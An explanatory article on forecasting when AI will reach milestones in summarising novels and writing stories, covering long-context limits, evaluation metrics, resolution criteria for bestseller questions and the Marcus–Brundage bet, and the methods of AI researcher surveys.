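# Forecasting when AI will reach milestones in writing and summarising, and measuring its progress

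## What is forecast and what counts as progress

Natural language generation is the production of text by a computer system. It includes weather reports that a program fills in from a table of measurements, summaries of long documents and, more recently, stories of many thousands of words. Most new systems run on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. People who fund, regulate or study AI want to know how much these systems will improve and how soon. Some of them name a milestone, meaning a stated level of capability such as a faithful summary of a whole novel, and estimate when a system will reach it. To understand such an estimate, a reader needs to know roughly how the systems write, how forecasters express doubt about a date, and how people judge the quality of text.

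### How a language model writes

*Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025) describes how older systems produced text in separate steps. The program selected the information, arranged it, chose words and names, grouped the items into sentences and then produced the text. Newsrooms still use templates of this sort to report earthquakes and election results, because a template does not invent facts.

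Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "so long and thanks for", where their model assigns the next word a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The computer picks one of these at random according to the probabilities. If it picks "all", that word is added to the text and the model runs again, now giving "the" a probability of 0.77. Each new word therefore depends on all the text before it, including the words the model has already written.

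The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. An English token is on average about three quarters of a word. Other languages need more tokens per word, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 in a German sentence of 12 words. After the first round of training on enormous amounts of text, developers train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Prompting works because this further training makes a summary the likely continuation when a user supplies a report and asks for one.

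### Why a long text is harder than a short one

The first difficulty is fitting the whole source into the model's input. A model can process only so many tokens in one request, a limit called the context window. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts this limit at about 2,048 tokens for GPT-3, or about 1,500 English words, and at up to a million tokens for later models, enough for almost any novel. In the standard design, doubling the length of the input quadruples the computing resources needed.

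A model may not make good use of a whole book even when the book fits in its context window. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to one million tokens. Most models' scores fell by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of length up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, the scores diverged, and some dropped abruptly. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that longer inputs made them significantly worse at keeping track of facts that change within the text. Models that performed similarly on simple recall differed in this ability.

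However, competing answers in a text may cause more errors than its length does. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), neutral filler barely affected accuracy on four of the five models, whereas adding one statement that gave a rival answer to the question multiplied the loss by between 9 and 110. The models were small and the filler tests mostly short, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems. If it does, novels are particularly difficult input, since a novel in which a character moves house twice contains three competing answers to the question of where she lives.

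Longer texts are harder to keep consistent. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, point out that characters, events and hints accumulate roughly in proportion to a story's length. But every new passage has to agree with all of them, so the work of staying consistent grows faster than the text. For example, ten established facts form 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and a hundred form 4,950.

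A long text also has to follow a plan, and models can miss even the simplest part of it, the length. When Wan and Chen asked for 10,000-word stories in a single pass, only 21% of first attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of the target, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A common remedy is to have the model write an outline and then one chapter at a time. This helps with structure, but the outline is written before the chapters, so a detail the model invents in chapter three doesn't constrain chapter nine unless something carries it forward.

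### Two capabilities as examples

Long-document summarisation means condensing a source of many thousands of words, such as a report or a novel, into a short account. The account should keep what matters and be faithful, meaning that it contains only what the source supports. *Attention Flows* (2026), for example, tested nine models on summarising 150 novels, the longest of which was 488,101 tokens. Half of the prompts contained the novel's full text and half contained only its title and author, because a model may be able to summarise an old and famous book from its training data without being given the text.

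*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text of 25 well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory. The full-text summaries were usually better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, the summaries from memory were better in many of the set-ups. The experiment was small, and language models judged the summaries. Still, a good summary of *Hamlet* is weak evidence that a system can summarise a book published last week, which is the ability most people have in mind when they forecast this milestone.

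Controllable narrative generation means writing a story that meets stated requirements. *TaleFrame* (2025), which presents a story-writing system, lists the course of the plot, the characters' actions and the story's structure among the things a user may want to control. Users may also want to control length and style. For example, in one of the four tasks in *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives a beginning and an ending, with little guidance on what happens in between, and must write a complete story of 8,000 to 10,000 words that connects them.

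A story written on request can fail by ignoring the request, for example by ending differently than asked. It can also contradict itself, which is a consistency error. In one story that Li and colleagues quote, a hospital file gives a patient's name as Michael Johnson, but his identity card reads Robert Wilson. A reader can prove an error like this by pointing to the two passages. Forecasters have also asked about the separate question of whether a story is good, for instance by asking when AI will write a *New York Times* bestseller.

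### How to read a date forecast

A forecast of a milestone is a probability spread over dates. For example, "10% by 2027, 50% by 2032, 90% by 2050" gives the chance that a system reaches the milestone by the end of each of those years. The figures are cumulative, so subtracting them gives a 40% chance for 2028 to 2032, another 40% for 2033 to 2050, and 10% for some later date or never. That averages 8 percentage points a year in the first period and just over 2 in the second. This forecaster thinks the milestone is fairly likely to come soon, but allows for a long wait if it does not.

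Reporting only the middle figure, 2032, leaves out all of this. That figure is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. If 2032 ended without the milestone, that would not show that the forecaster was wrong, but it would change the odds. Half of the original probability would be ruled out, and 40 of the remaining 50 percentage points fall before the end of 2050. If there were no other news, the chance of arrival by 2050 would therefore drop from 90% to 80%.

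Surveys can ask for the year by which a milestone reaches a given probability, or for its probability by a given year. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and used both methods. They asked half of the researchers for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half for its probability by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The aggregate forecast, a single distribution made from everyone's answers, gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. Someone planning a career might reasonably use the 2047 date, while a regulator who would be caught unprepared by an early arrival has more reason to use 2027.

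Some forecasts carry a condition that is easy to miss. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, asked when most of its panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly a system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, *if* it happens by then, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates, though this is approximate because the medians come from separate answers. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% some years after the headline date of 2050.

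The people who use such forecasts mostly have to act before the outcomes are known. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's account of its panel, observes that policymakers routinely consult experts, but little work systematically maps what those experts believe. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for a panel to forecast AI capabilities, adoption and economic impacts (*Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*). Economists also use forecasts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gathered predictions of AI's effects on the US economy.

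The evaluation group METR used forecasts to help interpret its measurements of how well AI systems do AI research, because there was no agreement on what those measurements implied. For *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), METR asked 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction, to estimate what would follow from several hypothetical results. Whatever forecasts are used for, writing and summarising tend to be a few items in a much longer list of AI milestones. Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers who supply forecasts are experts in AI but not necessarily in forecasting.

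### Three ways of grading text

A forecast about writing also needs a measure of how well systems write now, and these measures have changed a lot. Reiter (2026) recalls in *NLG Evaluation* that the 1990 international conference on natural language generation had 25 papers, none of which included a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. Authors described a technique and defended it on linguistic or engineering grounds. By 2010 quantitative evaluation was standard, and most of the scores came from counting words.

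Word-overlap metrics compare the system's text with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same task. BLEU measures how much of the system's wording appears in the reference. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the system's text. Both take little computation, which helps to explain their popularity. In *Text Generation*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) counted 69 papers from 2017 to 2023 that used or discussed BLEU and 46 that used or discussed ROUGE. But overlap can misjudge meaning. If the reference is "the king dies in the battle", the sentence "the king wins in the battle" shares five of its six words but is false, while "the monarch is killed in combat" shares only two but is correct. Reiter also objects that language models now sometimes write better than the person who wrote the reference, in which case similarity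 to the reference does not measure quality.

Human ratings don't need a reference. Readers score a text, often from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two. The results depend heavily on what researchers ask them. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had readers rate human and machine summaries separately for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, without knowing which was which. The human summaries led on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence, so whether these models had matched people depended on the quality being rated. Ratings are also slow and expensive, and Reiter warns that paid online raters may hand the job to a chatbot. He sees a shift towards having experts mark specific errors, which suits fluent writing with a few serious mistakes.

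In the newest method, a language model grades the text. This model judge is given a set of criteria and returns a score, a preference or a list of faults. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to search thousands of stories for contradictions, a task few human readers would complete, and required it to quote the conflicting passages. Model judges have biases, including favouring text like their own output, and Reiter complains that many researchers use them without first checking that they work for the task.

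Reiter expects that by 2036 evaluations will put much more weight on how generated text affects the people who use it, which few studies measure today. Such changes matter when forecasting milestones decades ahead. A forecaster who defined success in summarising as a certain ROUGE score in 2010 would have chosen the accepted standard of the time, but would now be waiting for a score that is a poor measure of the best systems.

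## Wording a milestone so that it can be decided

Two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether "AI will write a good novel by 2030" came true, because one might accept a novel that a person had edited heavily and the other might not. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "proto-question" for a question like this, which has a clear general direction but can't be settled objectively. It needs resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding whether and when a system has reached the milestone.

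Even experienced question writers sometimes get these rules wrong. Metaculus, a leading forecasting website, has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. They had language models write questions, and an expert who checked 100 of them annulled three. For two of the three, the sources the criteria relied on did not publish the necessary data. The model-written questions ran for about three months at most. A question about a writing milestone may stay open for ten years, which leaves more time for sources to disappear and for a phrase like "AI-generated" to change meaning.

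The rules also have to be written before the outcome is known. Carlini (2024) remarks in *You should forecast the future of AI* that people find it hard to remember what they thought impossible just a few years ago.

### Feasible or done

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for the task in less than a year if it chose to. They told respondents to ignore whether any lab would. One of the 39 tasks was to write a novel or short story "good enough to make it to the New ...". Under this definition, the task can count as feasible without anyone publishing, or even producing, such a work.

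Metaculus has asked about an event instead. In *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times...*, forecasters give the probability that such a book makes the bestseller list before 2030. In a companion question from 2022, *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times...*, they predict the date. However well the models write, reaching this milestone also requires somebody to publish such a book and enough people to buy it.

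AI will often be able to do something before the event happens, because a lab may see no profit in novels and a publisher may not want one from a machine. But the event can also come first if it doesn't really require the ability. In 1984 a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a collection of odd prose and verse that attracted attention because a computer program, Racter, had written it. It could have counted as the first published book by a machine, decades before a program could write a coherent chapter.

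Feasibility is closer to what most people want to know, but it is harder to check than whether a book has made the bestseller list, which comes out every week. Feasibility concerns what a lab could do if it tried, and if no lab tries, there may be no result to check. One way to make it easier to check is to set systems the task and see whether they can do it.

### How much help, and how much money

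All seven tasks that Grace and colleagues added in 2023 rule out further human input once the system has its instructions. The novel-writing task, which was also in their 2022 survey, has no such condition. One respondent may have imagined a model working alone, and another a novelist who prompts it for a year and discards nine chapters out of ten. The second is much easier for the model, and the aggregate forecast mixes answers about both.

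It is hard to define when an AI has written a book. In *Propel AI hands-on session*, Potts (2025) gave small groups the claim that by 2028 an AI would have written at least one novel on the *New York Times* list, with space to revise the wording. He mentioned two earlier works. GPT-3 wrote large parts of "Ghosts", a widely praised 2021 essay by Vauhini Vara. Amazon's page for *I Am Code*, a 2023 book of poems, lists the language model code-davinci-002 as the author and three people as editors. Whether a machine wrote these works depends on whether choosing and arranging text counts as writing.

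The same problem came up on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that users write. One question, *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI...*, required a book "making a serious claim to be written by an AI" to appear on the newspaper's bestseller page by the end of 2025. When a commenter asked how much human help was allowed, the question's creator replied that an AI-written book would still count if a person cut some silly passages, but a book that a person wrote and an AI edited would not. The creator admitted that there were many possible cases between these two. The question resolved as "no", so nobody had to decide which of them would count.

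A forecaster also needs to know the budget to tell whether a milestone is a demonstration or a product. The survey by Grace and colleagues defines "feasible" to allow up to a year's work by one of the richest labs in the world, but its broadest milestone requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A system that spends a million dollars on a novel could meet the first condition but not the second, because most novelists cost less than that.

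### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The terms also include a budget clause, a panel of judges and a rule for tasks that nobody attempts.

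At these stakes, Brundage breaks even if the probability of success is 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. They also promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. On the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage...*, users at one point gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

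Six of the ten tasks involve writing or understanding stories:

- summarising a new film without inventing anything, and answering questions about it
- reliably answering questions about new novels, including things the text only implies
- writing brief biographies and obituaries "without obvious hallucinations", meaning invented facts
- writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases
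- writing "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction"
- writing "Oscar-caliber screenplays"

The last two must involve little or no human help. The remaining tasks concern video games, computer code, mathematical proofs and "Nobel-caliber" discoveries. Three of the tasks are set at the level of a famous prize, and Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win the bet. He therefore needs the judges to accept at least one of those three, and the outcome may depend on what they think "caliber" means.

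The Pulitzer standard for books is the weakest part of the terms. A checker can find invented facts in an obituary by comparing it with reliable sources, but no similar procedure can settle whether a book that has not won a Pulitzer might have deserved one. Marcus and Brundage tightened two other tasks after publishing them. They specified that the biographies and obituaries should match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. They also narrowed the mathematics task from "arbitrary" proofs to 20 papers from different areas, all of which the system must convert successfully. It is much harder to replace the Pulitzer standard for novels with a count like this.

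The judges, whom both men must agree on, have broad discretion. They may consult anyone and take months to decide. This discretion helps with cases nobody foresaw, but a forecaster then has to predict the judges' opinions as well as the technology.

The terms also cover a task that nobody attempts. The judges are to ask whether it was technically feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, and should not count it as a failure just because no company saw a market for it. This protects Brundage, but it means the judges have to estimate whether an attempt would have succeeded. A bestseller question resolves to "no" if nobody tries because of a lack of commercial interest.

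### What "as good as a human" means

The ten tasks in the bet use three human standards: ordinary adults, experts and the most accomplished people alive. A question can name a human standard and still leave the comparison vague. In a Manifold question about books, *When will an AI model capable of autonomously generating accurate and complete...*, the summaries must be "comparable to human-generated summaries" and several pages long, for example 15% of the book's length, which is 15,000 words for a 100,000-word novel. The text doesn't specify which humans, how many errors are acceptable or who compares the summaries. It also requires such models to be "commonly available", which depends on how many people have adopted them. A Metaculus question with the same title once had a median forecast of August 2025. That month has passed, and the Manifold wording would not settle whether the milestone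 was reached by then.

A milestone should also specify how often a system must meet the standard. OpenAI built an early book-summarising system on GPT-3 and had people who had read the books rate its summaries out of 7. Human-written summaries averaged about 6. The system's summaries reached 6 only 5% of the time, and 5 about another 15% of the time. OpenAI could truthfully write that the system sometimes matched the average quality of human summaries, even though about 80% of its summaries scored below 5.

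### What a bestseller measures

A place on the New York Times bestseller list depends mainly on unit sales, which thousands of shops and other vendors report to the newspaper in confidence. *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* (Horowitz-Ghazi, 2026), a public radio report, describes how authors have tried to influence the rankings. In 1966 the novelist Jacqueline Susann worked out which bookshops reported to the newspaper, sent her readers there and bought copies of *Valley of the Dolls* herself. In 1995 it emerged that a business book's authors had hired a firm to buy copies in bulk. That year the newspaper began putting a small dagger beside books with bulk sales, but it still lists them.

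An AI company could do the same, and might consider it cheap advertising. It might not need to, because the first novel with a language model's name on the cover would be news, and some people would buy it out of curiosity. Once a book is on the list, the listing brings more sales, which the literary historian Laura McGrath described to Horowitz-Ghazi as a snowball effect. But a good novel could miss the list because readers or bookshops didn't want a machine's work.

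Disclosure also matters, because an author who uses a language model may have good reasons not to mention it, and the list doesn't show how a book was written. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, describes a study of self-published books in which the researchers had to find the ones written with AI by using a detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Some question writers avoid this difficulty by making disclosure part of the milestone. Metaculus' *When will the New York Times publish an article that it claims...* (2024) concerns an article that the newspaper "claims or acknowledges" to be entirely AI-written. Manifold's *Will an AI agent write a New York Times bestselling book...*, which runs to the end of 2028, requires the cover or title page to credit an AI as author or primary co-author, so a book that an AI wrote under a person's name doesn't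 count. The creator of the 2025 question, however, said that a book with Al Gore's name on the spine would count if Gore said that an AI had written it.

Because of these differences, the same book can meet the milestone under one wording but not another. The table below applies three of the wordings to five imaginary cases, ignoring the deadlines.

| Case | Grace and colleagues: good enough for the list | Manifold: an AI credited on the cover | Manifold: a serious claim of AI authorship |
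|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's model writes an excellent novel, which nobody publishes | Yes | No | No |
| A famous novelist secretly puts their name on a model's novel, and it sells well | Probably, though the name may have sold it | No | No |
| The same novelist announces that the model wrote it | Probably | No | Yes |
| A person writes a bestseller and credits it to a model as a stunt | No | Yes | Yes, if the claim seems serious |
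| A company buys thousands of copies of its model's dull novel | No | Yes | Yes |

The type of book matters too. The 2025 question covered the top five titles in 11 categories, and a commenter noticed that four of the categories were for children or young adults. A picture book with a few hundred words of text could therefore have qualified. Potts's claim specified a novel, which excludes picture books.

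Whether an AI writes a bestseller is therefore weak evidence of how well AI writes. The question mostly measures the book market, so it is still useful to someone who wants to forecast that market.

### Milestones along the way

A distant milestone gives no information until it arrives. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes looking for early warning signs, called canaries after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Experts first list the capabilities that a particular development would require. They then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means, at a minimum, that progress on A allows further progress on B. The canaries are capabilities with many outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck through which all progress must pass.

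Cremer and Whittlestone's language-model example concerns social bots that manipulate voters. The organisers would first interview people who run online political campaigns about what holds them back. They might answer that voters leave a conversation when they realise they are talking to a bot, which would make the bot's command of language the bottleneck. Specialists in machine learning, child language development and evolutionary biology would then meet to map the language skills a better bot needs, and vote if they couldn't agree. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that sentiment analysis, the ability to recognise the attitude or emotion in a text, might turn out to be a canary. Regulators could then monitor research on it before convincing bots appeared.

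This is only an illustration, and Cremer and Whittlestone did not carry out the interviews or the workshop. In another example, on human-level AI, they interviewed 25 experts but drew the graph themselves. The method also relies on capabilities arriving one after another, with time in between. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a canary could instead lead to the later steps very quickly. Language models make this more likely, because one round of training can improve many skills at once.

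The method could still help with long texts. A graph for fiction might include the ability to keep track of facts that change, such as where a character lives, with arrows leading to writing a consistent novel and to summarising a novel correctly. That ability would be a reasonable canary for both, and researchers already test it. But a canary needs resolution criteria as much as the final milestone does. "Flexible memory", one of the canaries in the graph for human-level AI, would be as hard to judge as "a good novel".

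### A decidable milestone for summaries

For summarising an unseen novel of about 100,000 words, the criteria could read as follows.

> Each year, organisers test the top three systems on a public ranking chosen in advance. The test uses 20 unpublished novels of 90,000 to 110,000 words, each by a different author. A system receives the full text and a fixed instruction, has no web access or human help, and may spend up to $100 per novel. Only its first answer counts, and this must be a summary of 1,000 to 1,500 words. Three people who have read the novel grade the summary without knowing who or what wrote it. It passes if it covers at least 16 of 20 key points that the novel's author listed beforehand, with no major errors and at most two minor ones. A statement is an error if at least two graders judge that the novel contradicts it or does not support it. An error is major if it misrepresents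 the ending, or who did something important and why. The milestone is reached when a system passes on at least 18 of the 20 novels and then does so again on 20 new ones. If nobody runs the test before the forecast's deadline, the question is void.

Unpublished novels prevent a system from relying on its memory of a famous book, but a model could still guess the ending of many romances from the opening. The organisers should give a model only the first chapter, ask it for the rest of the plot and replace any key point it guesses correctly. A system that tries to avoid errors by being vague would miss key points, since "Anna may have sold the house" should not earn the point for selling it.

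A less obvious loophole is that a system can pass by luck. A system that produces an acceptable summary 80% of the time has about a 21% chance of passing on at least 18 of 20 novels. If three such systems take the test and their results are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one passes. Requiring the same system to pass a second round reduces this to about 12%, while a system that produces an acceptable summary 95% of the time still has an 85% chance of passing both rounds. The second round has to use new novels because the developers' computers will already have processed the first set.

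The thresholds also need testing on human summaries. If professional readers' summaries met them for only 12 of 20 novels, the milestone would demand much more than human performance, and forecasters should know that. With three graders for each of 20 novels, each round would take about 400 hours for the reading alone, since a 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute.

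### A decidable milestone for novels

A milestone for writing to a plan has to cover obedience, consistency and some minimum of interest to readers.

> Each year, organisers choose three systems as in the summary test. Ten novelists then each write a 2,000-word plan with 40 numbered requirements, including the main events in order, the ending, the point of view and ten facts that change during the story. From each plan, a system writes a novel of 90,000 to 110,000 words for at most $1,000. Nobody edits the text, chooses between versions or restarts the system. A novel passes if it satisfies three conditions. First, at least two of three graders agree that it meets 38 or more of the requirements, including the ending. Second, it has no more confirmed consistency errors than the median of ten recent novels from established publishers, which the same checkers search in the same way. Third, at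 least five of nine regular readers of the genre, who don't know its origin, report that they would have finished it without being paid. A system reaches the milestone when it passes on at least eight of the ten plans. If nobody runs the test before the forecast's deadline, the question is void.

The easiest way to cheat is to summarise the planned events. "That winter Anna found the letter, forgave her brother and sold the house" covers three events in one sentence, so the graders should count an event only if it takes place in a scene. A system could also avoid contradictions by stating very few facts, which is why the plan includes facts that have to change. It could also copy existing text, so the organisers should check the novels with plagiarism detectors, which Grace and colleagues required the school history essay in their survey to pass.

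A fixed limit on consistency errors would be simpler than a comparison with published novels, but its difficulty would change over time because the number of errors found depends on how thoroughly checkers look. If they use a model judge to suggest possible contradictions, a better judge will find more in the same book. Basing the limit on the errors that the same judge helps find in published novels would correct for this. People should still confirm each error, because some contradictions are deliberate, as when a character lies or a narrator is unreliable.

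The condition about finishing the novel is deliberately modest. A mediocre thriller can meet it, but a tedious 100,000-word novel can't, even if it is consistent and follows the instructions. Readers may be kinder or harsher if they suspect a machine wrote the novel, so the organisers should mix in published novels without identifying them.

The plan needs a length limit because a very detailed plan would leave the system little to invent. A 2,000-word plan is about 2% of the length of the novel. With a 50,000-word plan, a system could pass mainly by expanding what the novelist had already written.

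## Surveying AI researchers

Once a milestone is clearly worded, AI researchers are an obvious group to ask when it will be reached. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed them in 2016, 2022 and 2023, mostly with the same questions. Another team asked researchers many of these questions in 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compares the answers with those from 2016.

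These surveys cover four tasks that involve producing text: a history essay, a bestselling novel, a hit song and a translation. None of them has a question about summarising a document, so they give no date for a faithful summary of a novel.

### The respondents and the questions

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. In 2016, 352 authors from two of these conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, replied. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from the same two conferences. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal, and received 2,778 replies. They also offered each respondent $50, after a trial in which people were substantially more likely to reply if they expected payment.

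The 39 tasks in the 2023 survey range from folding laundry to writing a machine-learning paper. To keep the survey to about 15 minutes, Grace and colleagues gave each respondent four tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates. Each estimate consists of three years, each paired with a probability. Half of the respondents always named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half always gave probabilities for fixed periods.

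Some of the answers needed cleaning. In 2023, 206 respondents gave probabilities that fell for later years, which is inconsistent, because a task that is feasible by 2033 is also feasible by 2043. Grace and colleagues removed 555 such answers. They also changed "2033" to 10 when a respondent had typed it instead of a number of years, and recorded "never" as 100 million years.

### From three answers to one date

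Three points do not give a probability for every year, so Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, from a family of curves that suits waiting times, to each person's answers. Two numbers determine the curve. The scale stretches it along the time axis, and the shape sets how the yearly chance of arrival changes as the wait goes on. They search numerically for the shape and scale that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's.

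The next step is to average the curves year by year. For example, the aggregate probability for 2035 is the mean of everyone's probabilities for 2035. The aggregate date is the year in which the mean probability reaches 50%, which can be far from the average of the dates people gave.

One person's median for a milestone might be 5 years and another's 50. If each person's forecast follows an exponential curve, the simplest gamma curve, the chance of the milestone arriving in the coming year stays the same until it arrives. Someone with a median of *m* years then gives a probability of 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*) that the milestone arrives within *t* years.

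| Years from now | Person with a median of 5 years | Person with a median of 50 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 13 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 27.5 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 116 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The aggregate median is about 13 years, although the average of the two medians, 5 and 50, is 27.5. The optimist thinks success within 13 years is very likely, which brings the mean probability to 50% even though the pessimist still thinks it unlikely. The pessimist's forecast matters more later on, so the average takes 116 years to reach 90%, while the optimist's forecast takes 17. Neither person believes the aggregate forecast, so a planner who took "13 years" for a typical expert's view would be mistaken.

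Averaging the years themselves would be worse, because a few extreme answers would dominate the result. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data, including forecasts for the broadest milestone, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who named the number of years until a 50% chance of this gave a median of 20 and a mean of 1,310. In the 2019 survey, one of 17 respondents answered 1,000 years for a 50% chance of an AI bestseller, which helped to raise the mean to 73 years, compared with a median of 15.

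### The dates for writing tasks

The medians in the table below come from Zhang and colleagues, who summarise the individual answers from 2016 and 2019. Grace and colleagues plot the 2022 and 2023 dates on a chart but don't list them. The last column therefore shows a figure they do report, which is how much the wait for a 50% chance shortened between those two surveys. They calculated it by discarding the most extreme answers and averaging the rest, and the brackets show the confidence interval.

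| Task | Median wait for a 50% chance, 2016 | Median wait for a 50% chance, 2019 | Median chance within ten years, 2016 | Median chance within ten years, 2019 | Shortening of the wait, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 7 years (2023) | 10 years (2029) | 25% | 85% | 1.2 years (−0.2 to 2.7) |
| *New York Times* bestseller | 30 years (2046) | 15 years (2034) | 1% | 20% | 6.1 years (2.4 to 9.7) |
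| US Top 40 song | 10 years (2026) | 5.5 years (2025) | 28% | 60% | 2.6 years (−1.2 to 6.5) |
| Translation | 7 years (2023) | 5 years (2024) | 50% | 80% | 2.7 years (−2.3 to 7.6) |

The 2016 and 2019 figures are rough, since each is the median of 11 to 26 answers. The tasks also changed a little. AI Impacts asked about an essay for a high-school class, and Zhang and colleagues about a ten-page essay for a college class. They also replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public", to make forecasts easier to check later. Their novel had to reach the bestseller list, whereas AI Impacts asked for a novel or short story good enough to reach it. These changes make the 2019 milestones harder, so they can't explain why most of the dates came out earlier, but they may explain why the wait for the essay grew.

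By 2023, researchers gave all four tasks, and most of the others, at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years (by 2033). Grace and colleagues list six tasks expected to take longer, including wiring a new house (17 years) and carrying out and writing up a publishable machine-learning study (19 years).

Respondents therefore expected AI to produce a bestselling novel well before a good paper in their own field. They could be right, because the paper also requires experiments. But people may also see more of the difficulties in work they do themselves. When Grace and colleagues asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, the most common category of answer was computing and mathematics, with 91 replies, compared with 39 for arts, entertainment and media. If AI researchers underrate the difficulty of other people's jobs, their date for the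 novel is too early. A survey of novelists and editors might show the opposite bias.

### Why the 2016 bestseller forecast has several dates

The original report on the 2016 survey gave 2049 as the date for the bestseller milestone. Zhang and colleagues gave 2059, from the same survey, and the table above gives 2046. All three dates correctly summarise a small group's answers.

The earliest date, 2046, is the simplest estimate. It is based on the 15 respondents who gave the number of years until a 50% chance, and their median answer was 30. It leaves out 12 others, who gave probabilities for fixed periods and were more doubtful. Their median probabilities were 20% within 20 years and 62% within 50.

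The survey's organisers arrived at 2049 by using both groups, fitting a gamma curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but then took the median shape and median scale parameters and drew a single curve from those. That curve reaches 50% in 2059.

In the two-person example, averaging the curves gives 13 years, while Zhang and colleagues' method gives 27.5, because both people's curves have the same shape and the median of two scales is the point halfway between them. Zhang and colleagues chose their method because it is less sensitive to outliers and because earlier research had found that it leads to more accurate forecasts. For human-level AI in the 2019 survey, however, the two methods gave almost the same median date.

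A comparison between surveys has to use the same method for each. By the method of Zhang and colleagues, the forecast date for AI writing a bestseller moved 25 years earlier between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, from 2059 to 2034. By the raw medians, it moved 12 years earlier, from 2046 to 2034. Comparing the well-known figure of 2049 with the 2034 from 2019 gives a difference of 15 years, but part of that comes from the change of method.

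### How the form of the question changes the answer

Respondents asked for the probability that AI will reach a milestone by a given year tend to imply later dates than respondents asked for the year by which it will reach a given probability. This framing effect appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, the aggregate forecast for the broadest milestone reached 50% after 17 years among respondents who named years and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 lies between the two, 24 years after the survey.

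The effect is also visible before any curve-fitting. According to Adamczewski, respondents asked how long it would take for this milestone to have a 50% chance of being reached gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median did not reach 50% until they were asked about 40 years.

The 2016 answers about the bestseller contradict each other more sharply. Respondents who were asked how long it would take to reach a 10% probability gave a median of 10 years. Respondents who were asked for the probability within 10 years should then have answered about 10%, but their median was 1%. The two forms of the question therefore produced a tenfold difference in estimated probability, although some of it may be due to chance because one group had 15 people and the other had 12.

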